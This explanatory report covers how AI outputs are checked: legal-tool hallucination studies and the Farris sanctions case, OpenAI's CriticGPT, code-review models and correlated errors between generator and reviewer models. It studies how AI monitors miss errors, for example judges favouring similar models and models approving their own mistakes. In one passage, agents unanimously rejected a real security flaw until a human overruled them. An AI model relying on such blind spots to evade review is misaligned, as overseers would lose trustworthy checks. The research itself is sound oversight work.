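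Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected when the first version of the study came out in May 2024. It covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used the wrong product, since it did not intend Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes. The researchers replied that the company had refused their repeated requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three. LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate for its product. It also said that it had released an improved system in late April, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. The study does not cover the newer system.

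Thomson Reuters also said that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests. Two lawyers graded the answers to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The company reasonably objected that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely or never ask. Part of the gap between 90% and 42% may also come from the grading, because the Stanford team did not count incomplete answers as accurate and failed any answer that contained a false statement. But Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its definition of accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

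The marketing became more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* tracked the changes through archived web pages. LexisNexis replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's post and deleted the opening paragraph, which had repeated the original promise. In one US case, a lawyer cited that paragraph to defend relying on the tool, and later had to pay a $3,500 fine. Casetext, which developed the legal assistant CoCounsel and was later bought by Thomson Reuters, had claimed that the tool "does not make up facts". In later marketing, Thomson Reuters referred to reducing errors and told users to verify everything.

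By August 2024 Thomson Reuters had publicly acknowledged that errors would continue. Dahn (2024), head of Westlaw's product management, wrote in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that even if only 1% of answers contained an error, lawyers would still have to check all of them. But he considered most errors fairly harmless. He argued that if an answer is right but cites the wrong case, a lawyer who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them requires a reader to open the source, understand it and judge its authority. Both sides accept that lawyers have to read the sources to find these errors, but they disagree about whether busy lawyers will do so.

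### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how lawyer Steven Howe's reliance on CoCounsel affected a criminal appeal. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which raised the sentence range recommended by federal guidelines, and Farris appealed against that finding. He could not afford a lawyer, so the court had appointed Howe to represent him at public expense.

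Howe told a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the appeal brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and later prepared a reply brief in the same way. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources.

| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
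|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the sentencing guidelines | A quotation that being present at an offence, or knowing of it, does not make someone a participant | No such quotation in the commentary |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a similar finding, with a quotation about "decision-making authority" | The quotation is false, and the court had upheld the finding |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court set aside the finding because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone | The quotation is false, the defendant had admitted being a supervisor, and the court ruled on an unrelated point about counting |

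All three sources are real, so a check that each citation exists would have passed the brief. A program that searched each source for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations. The misstated rulings are harder to catch automatically because a reviewer has to understand what each court decided, but reading the two cases would have revealed them.

When the court ordered him to explain, Howe admitted that AI had generated the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. He said he was unfamiliar with the program, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and had never used it this way for an appeal. He had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The judges acknowledged his candour but held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. They also cited the Stanford study to warn that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from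 a trusted legal company.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case, referred him for possible discipline and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar. Farris had done nothing wrong in the matter, but he had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs before the court would consider his sentence. The opinion does not establish how often CoCounsel makes such errors, or whether the tool retrieved the two cases and misread them or wrote about them without retrieving them.

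### Comparisons with human lawyers

The Stanford study had no human comparison, though lawyers also make mistakes without AI. *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, included one. Vals AI collected 200 research questions from large US law firms and later discarded one because of an error. In July 2025 it put them to ChatGPT and three specialised products called Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

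The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, according to LawSites, the products scored 79% to 81% and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was as accurate as the specialised tools, but its citations scored 70% against their average of 76%, which suggests that a legal database still helped.

These percentages include partial credit. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors or omissions could still get two. A product that earned three points on 40% of its answers and two on the rest would score 80%, so that score does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. The Vals results therefore can't show whether hallucination has declined since the Stanford study. The questions also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error.

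Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and trailed by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, roughly three times the actual lead, so they don't reliably measure how far ahead the AI products were.

The lawyers did better when a question depended on unstated context. One question asked about remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and got full marks. Some AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that covered several jurisdictions.

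The largest companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the study. vLex entered its Vincent AI tool but withdrew before publication, as Vals AI's rules allowed. A vLex spokesperson told LawSites that the test did not suit enterprise tools. Whatever vLex's reason, companies that can withdraw after testing are more likely to do so when their results are bad. The study is good evidence that some AI products could match lawyers working without AI, but it provides no evidence about Westlaw or Lexis.

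Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial with 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan publication, reports that each student completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

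vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) emphasises that work done with Vincent AI contained fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and even fewer than students produced unaided. vLex sells the tool, but the comparison is useful because it counts the errors of people without AI as well. The result is compatible with the Stanford findings. The students could correct a draft before handing it in, whereas the Stanford team graded whatever the tool produced. The trial also tested retrieval and reasoning in separate products, so it does not measure what they would achieve together.

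### Errors in 2026

Since these studies, the companies have replaced the products or changed the models behind them. LexisNexis' *Lexis+ AI Legal Research Platform & AI Assistant* now calls the product Lexis+ with Protégé and promises answers based on authoritative content, with citations that users can verify. LLRX argues that legal tools are much better than in 2024 and that people should stop judging current products by the Stanford rates. It also rejects the claim that newer methods have ended hallucination.

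*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. These results are not for Westlaw or Lexis, but they are a reason not to assume that a newer model will cite more reliably.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total depends on how many people use AI and how carefully courts look for errors, so it cannot give an error rate for any tool. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* notes that most of the errors in an earlier count of more than 400 cases came from consumer chatbots, not legal research products.

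Specialised legal research tools still produce some faulty citations. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools often cited cases that did not support the principle they were cited for. When the defender asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the answer sounded reasonable, but the cited case did not say what the tool claimed. In October 2026, six months after *Farris*, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate.

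## CriticGPT, a second model that looks for errors

The false quotations in *Farris* reached the court because nobody compared the draft with the cases it cited. A reviewer model can make such checks on every draft. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. As ChatGPT improved, raters found its mistakes harder to spot. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short program, then quotes the parts that look wrong and comments on each.

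### Training on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

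The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic with PPO, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

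When a program contained a planted bug, the rater knew at least one error that a good critique had to mention. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an unaltered program was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

In one example, a user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in "/safedir_private". CriticGPT pointed out the flaw and suggested a safer check. In the same critique, it exaggerated the danger of other lines, including a harmless one that opened the file for reading.

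### Recall and precision

A reviewer's recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that fall on wrong answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones.

recall = 80 / 100 = 80%

precision = 80 / (80 + 90) = 47%

Twenty of the 830 unflagged answers contain errors, a rate of 2.4%, down from 10% before review. But fewer than half of the 170 flags are correct.

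Precision also depends on how common errors are. If developers improve the generator until only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer with the same rates flags 8 of them and 99 correct ones, so its precision drops to 7%.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also invented more. To control this trade-off, they added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the trained critic reviews a program:

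1. The software makes the critic start by quoting part of the program, and generates four possible critiques.
2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each of the two, in four different ways.
4. It repeats the selection and extension until it has completed four rounds and produced 28 critiques, then picks the one with the highest value of

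reward + λ × (number of quoted passages)

λ sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 1.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 0.4. The search picks the short critique if λ is below 0.2 and the long one if it is above. OpenAI can therefore make the critic more or less aggressive without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT.

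### CriticGPT against human reviewers

OpenAI tested the critic on planted bugs left out of its training data and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. Raters who had a description of the known bug then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

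Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know particular software libraries. The natural bugs were relatively easy for people, since a person had already found each one, so this part of the test gives little information about mistakes that people usually miss.

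CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added them. They mainly improved the precision of the final critiques, while CriticGPT mainly improved recall. These critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone. Raters preferred the team's critiques to an unaided person's 60% of the time.

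OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers previously rated flawless without seeing a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The difference suggests that the critic found real mistakes, but the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a false critique, which OpenAI acknowledges can happen. Even if every contractor judged correctly, about three-quarters of the critic's reports did not identify a serious problem.

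### Harder and longer tasks

CriticGPT did not significantly help people judge difficult competition programs. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The researchers had to generate many attempts to find correct solutions, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They suspect this imbalance explains the result. They also used an early critic without the search procedure.

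The answers in the main training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens. McAleese and colleagues did not test CriticGPT on programs made of several files, or on bugs that arise from many separate lines and so cannot be quoted in one place. They also did not train a generator on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they did not establish that catching more bugs leads to a better ChatGPT.

Newer models can check much longer outputs, though with more errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a long output met a requirement, one requirement at a time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on requirements the output met and its accuracy on those it did not. The best score was 94.7% on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 89.4% on records of coding work averaging 49,400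 tokens. Individual human annotators scored about the same, 94.5% and 90.5%.

Some failures occurred because the reviewer checked the wrong thing. In one simplified example, hidden instructions barred an assistant from revealing passwords and similar secrets, or from mentioning this rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. This broke the requirement to keep the instructions hidden, but the reviewer passed the output because the assistant had not revealed the key.

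### Why people ignore a reviewer

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, trained as part of its Codex coding models. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company explains that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. For the new reviewer it accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because engineers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. It wanted comments with a high value of

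P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed error would take an engineer 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a flag takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. At the earlier example's 47% precision, checking a flag saves about 16 minutes on average. At 7% precision, it wastes about 10, so an engineer can sensibly ignore the reviewer.

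If the error would waste ten hours instead, even flags with 7% precision are worth checking. A hospital might reason this way about a dangerous dose. But the staff who check the flags mostly see false alarms. There is a 39% chance that the first dozen flags are all false, and someone who has checked a dozen for nothing may start skipping them. If staff check only a random half of the flags, a recall of 80% falls to 40% in practice.

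False alarms have already overwhelmed some people who receive bug reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently ended their rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026 the security company HackerOne paused a larger reward programme, citing the volume of AI-assisted reports.

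Trębacz and colleagues recommend different reviewers for training and deployment. During training, a reviewer can be oversensitive because no person has to read its false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. They also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

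### How often developers act on the comments

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Pull requests are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for human-written code and 46% for code written entirely by Codex. The same underlying model writes the Codex code and reviews it, and these rates do not measure how many errors it missed in both roles.

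Independent studies give a wide range of figures, partly because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on public Python projects. Developers marked as resolved 72.9% of the discussions started by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing the code. The researchers also read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 112 of them the developer defended the code as intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking the discussion as resolved.

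*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure and found a much lower figure. It counted proposed replacement code as adopted only if the final program contained something close to it. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI proposals and 56.5% of human ones. In a sample of 383 rejected AI proposals, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so the AI may have been right about the bug and wrong only about the fix. Adoption rates are therefore not the same as precision. Human reviewers may also help decide whether a change is merged, which gives the developer another reason to adopt their proposals.

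Evidence on the results of AI review is weaker. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The study attributes the gap to noisy comments. In 60% of the abandoned AI-reviewed requests, at most 30% of the comments contained keywords for important problems. But the study did not measure the noise in requests that developers merged, and the gap may also arise because people give less attention to changes they don't want. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies in this field, many using the same collection of pull requests, reach opposite conclusions depending on which tools and projects they include.

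### Telling a reviewer to find fault

Developers can instruct a reviewer to assume that an answer is wrong and look for the reason. This mainly makes the model report problems on weaker evidence, without giving it new knowledge, so it tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Just asking for an explanation and a fix can have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o judge one collection of programs. When they asked for these as well as a verdict, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

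Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six current models and found a much smaller effect. Some programs labeled correct in the collections had bugs. In 29 of 39 newly discovered cases, a reviewer that rejected the program had named the actual defect. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs either way.

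At those rates, if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, precision falls from about 75% to 65%. In return, the developer gets an explanation that makes the flag quicker to check and, for a buggy program, a fix that passes the tests 93% of the time. Accepting fixes without checking them is still risky, because 29% of the fixes for correct programs broke the program or did not run.

Instructions that discourage a reviewer from reporting problems may do more harm than adversarial instructions do good. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested different wordings on models looking for security flaws. Warning them that a missed flaw could lead to a breach changed their verdicts little. Telling them that marking code as safe would keep work moving made them miss many more flaws, including obvious ones. OpenAI's standard review instructions, in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, are fairly neutral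 and describe the code as the work of "another engineer".

An adversarial instruction has the opposite effect when developers apply it to bug reports. Agarwal used AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software, and told other agents to disprove each report. These reviewers eliminated about 79% of some 171 reports, which left few enough for a person to handle. But they also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they judged that an attacker would need an impractical 174-megabyte file. After Agarwal overruled them, another agent found a way to trigger the flaw with a 4.8-kilobyte file. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and did not compare it with a version without adversarial instructions, so the instruction's own contribution is unknown.

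### Running the code and reading the repository

Agarwal's project wrongly identified a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. More than 80 agents worked on the project's first OpenSSL search, and all ten dedicated reviewers agreed that an attacker could learn about encrypted messages from the program's responses. Another agent compiled the software and ran three test cases. The responses would have differed if the flaw were real, but they were identical. The earlier agents had all made the same mistaken assumption about what happens after a decryption step, and more reasoning from that assumption could not have exposed it. Agarwal then required a test before reporting any security flaw.

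A test can also mislead. In another of Agarwal's searches, a program written to show that an encryption library leaked information appeared to confirm a leak, but it had detected its own calculation. Tests that cover only ordinary cases add little. Farrag gave reviewers the results of running each task's own examples, and with corrected labels, this had no clear effect on false alarms. Many of the remaining disagreements involved unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or repeated values, that the examples did not include.

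Access to the whole repository, the collection of files that make up a program, helps with a different kind of error. A reviewer that receives only the changed lines cannot check whether another file already handles a suspected problem, or whether the change will break something elsewhere. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than with the changed lines alone. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

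A reviewer of medical or legal answers can get similar context from a patient's record or the full text of a court decision. But it has no equivalent of running the code to check its criticisms. For example, nobody can try a drug dose on a patient to see whether the reviewer was right.

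## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewer models each miss 20% of a generator's wrong answers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 4% of wrong answers (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8%, more than twice as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

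joint misses = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers that the two reviewers miss. Their product, 0.04 in the example, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same answers. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a reviewer's results vary between catching and missing. It is 0.4 for a reviewer that misses 20%, so the second term is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.048, and the total is 0.088.

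The same formula applies to a generator and its reviewer. If each would get 10% of a set of questions wrong and the correlation is 0.3, both would be wrong on 3.7% of them. The reviewer would be wrong on 37% of the questions that the generator got wrong, compared with 10% of all the questions. The reviewer is most likely to approve the generator's answer when it would have given the same wrong answer.

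### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It uses two public collections of results. One, from Stanford's HELM project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions.

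On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

Models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also did so more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so a developer who paired them for variety would have gained almost nothing. The researchers knew of no public information linking the two models.

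Some of this agreement may come from the tests rather than from shared gaps in knowledge. Test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, which would raise the matching rate even for unrelated models. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If two accurate models both choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong, the study counts it as a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors, so it could explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy.

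Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar rise with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions by chance. The researchers subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

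To find the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities the two models give each option, add up the products and average the result over all questions. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that are 70% accurate on questions with ten options, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/9, or 0.50. If their observed agreement is 0.60, their similarity is 0.2.

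Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. The similarity of their mistakes rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this, and the rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. The cause remains unknown. The study dates from February 2025, so it doesn't cover current models.

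### Why judges overrate models like themselves

Language models tend to rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found this bias, and note that public rankings judged by a model usually exclude that model to avoid it. They tested whether excluding the judge is enough.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide, from their own knowledge, whether answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions were right. They measured the models' accuracy with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% to 41%. Across all the models, similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with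 correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 that were weaker for the larger judges. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

Judges can overrate some models even without a bias toward a familiar style. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the other models. In an invented example, the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets only 60 right, all among those 80. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge to 12 of the remaining 20 questions, it scores 72% instead of 60%. A stronger model that gets the same 80 right plus ten more, and shares six of its ten errors with the judge, scores 86% instead of 90%, because the judge marks its ten extra correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues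 found this pattern for every judge on Helm, and the inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

A hospital or law firm that uses one model to measure another's error rate could therefore underestimate it. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate for each pair of models, using a sample of questions with known answers.

### Models that accept their own errors

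In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small open models could check their own answers to questions about medical images, such as which side of the body a finding is on. The questions came from five collections. After a model had answered, the researchers gave it the image, question and answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Across both right and wrong answers, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

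These models might simply approve most answers. To test whether they favor their own errors, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each generator's errors were, a model's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, those odds ratios mean that it accepts about 78% to 93% of its own.

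One possible explanation is that seeing a proposed answer biases the reviewer. A common remedy is to hide the answer, have the reviewer solve the problem again and compare the two results. In this experiment, 79.0% of new attempts at questions the model had got wrong repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer. Hiding the answer doesn't help much if the model misreads the image the same way each time.

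The errors also persisted through repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues had the models review and revise their answers for five rounds. Depending on the collection, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, and the reviewer had approved them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct.

Asking a narrower question worked better. Suppose the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and a new attempt places it in the right. The software queries a fresh run of the model only about which side the shadow is on, without showing it either answer, and keeps the approval only if the reply supports the original answer. An early version of this check withdrew 23.9% of the mistaken approvals and 12.1% of the correct ones. Jin and colleagues developed the idea into a method called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout.

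The early version of the check missed most of the mistaken approvals. Larger models may do better than the six tested, and medical images appear to be unusually hard. Five of the six models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers about general images.

### Mixing model families

If a model misses its own errors when it reviews its output, an obvious remedy is to use a reviewer model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 open models from five families, the largest with 405 billion weights. Pairs of models judged the same written claims, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. They took each model's verdict from its text output and also from a probe, a small program trained to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

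With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from the same family and 0.35 for pairs from different families, while the share that both accepted was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

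The formula explains why a lower correlation had so little effect. For two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces their joint misses from 8.8% to 7.2%. Lowering both miss rates to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.3 reduces them to 6.1%. Replacing one reviewer with a less correlated one can increase joint misses if the replacement is less accurate. With a correlation of only 0.1, a reviewer that misses 20% of errors and one that misses 35% jointly miss 8.9%, slightly more than the original pair's 8.8%. In the experiment, individual pairs jointly accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so testing a particular pair is more informative than checking which companies made the models.

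Testing whether two models make the same mistakes normally requires claims with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by giving both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and a program can detect the contradiction without checking the arithmetic. If both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so the program misses the shared error. The check therefore gives a lower bound on shared errors, which is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves.

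The researchers also trained a detector to pick out shared errors using the models' internal activity. They tested it on pairs containing one shared error and one claim that both models had rightly accepted, where guessing would score 50%. The detector ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it had trained on, and between 64% and 66% of the time on new collections of claims.

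Adding more models has similar limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Even a model with a very different design may make the same errors as a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared one called Jev with three ordinary language models on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had graded. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model cost less than using the language model for everything, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points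 over the best single judge.

In that study, an error is a grade that differs from the human grade. On most collections with graded scales, Jev and the language models were stricter than the human graders, so some shared errors may reflect a similar marking standard rather than a shared misunderstanding. A false medical claim that two models both accept is a clearer case of shared misunderstanding.

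### Evidence that leading models differ

Tests of more capable models seem more encouraging. In June 2026, Peng and colleagues tested how well models check long outputs against written requirements. They also compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, any two models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for records of coding work. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, Claude was stricter than the others about facts and formatting.

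This overlap is small but larger than chance would produce. Judging by their balanced accuracy, the three models got roughly 7% of the report items and 13% of the coding items wrong. If their errors were unrelated, then of the items that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both would be wrong on about 4% for reports and 7% for coding. If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap this way, their figures imply correlations between 0.2 and 0.25, close to the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found for one kind of probe, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

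A strict model that rejects good work and a lenient one that accepts bad work will rarely make the same error. If a developer blocks every answer that either model rejects, the pair will catch more errors, but it will also block all the good answers that the strict model rejects.

Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict from three to five runs of the same reviewer model improved accuracy, but more runs added little. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, but not those the model makes every time.

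Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with a second review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Reviewers received only the finished text. Two reviews by Claude in separate sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

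In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if their results had been unrelated. The calculated correlation between their misses was about 0.3, so the two models were far from independent but still different enough to be useful together.

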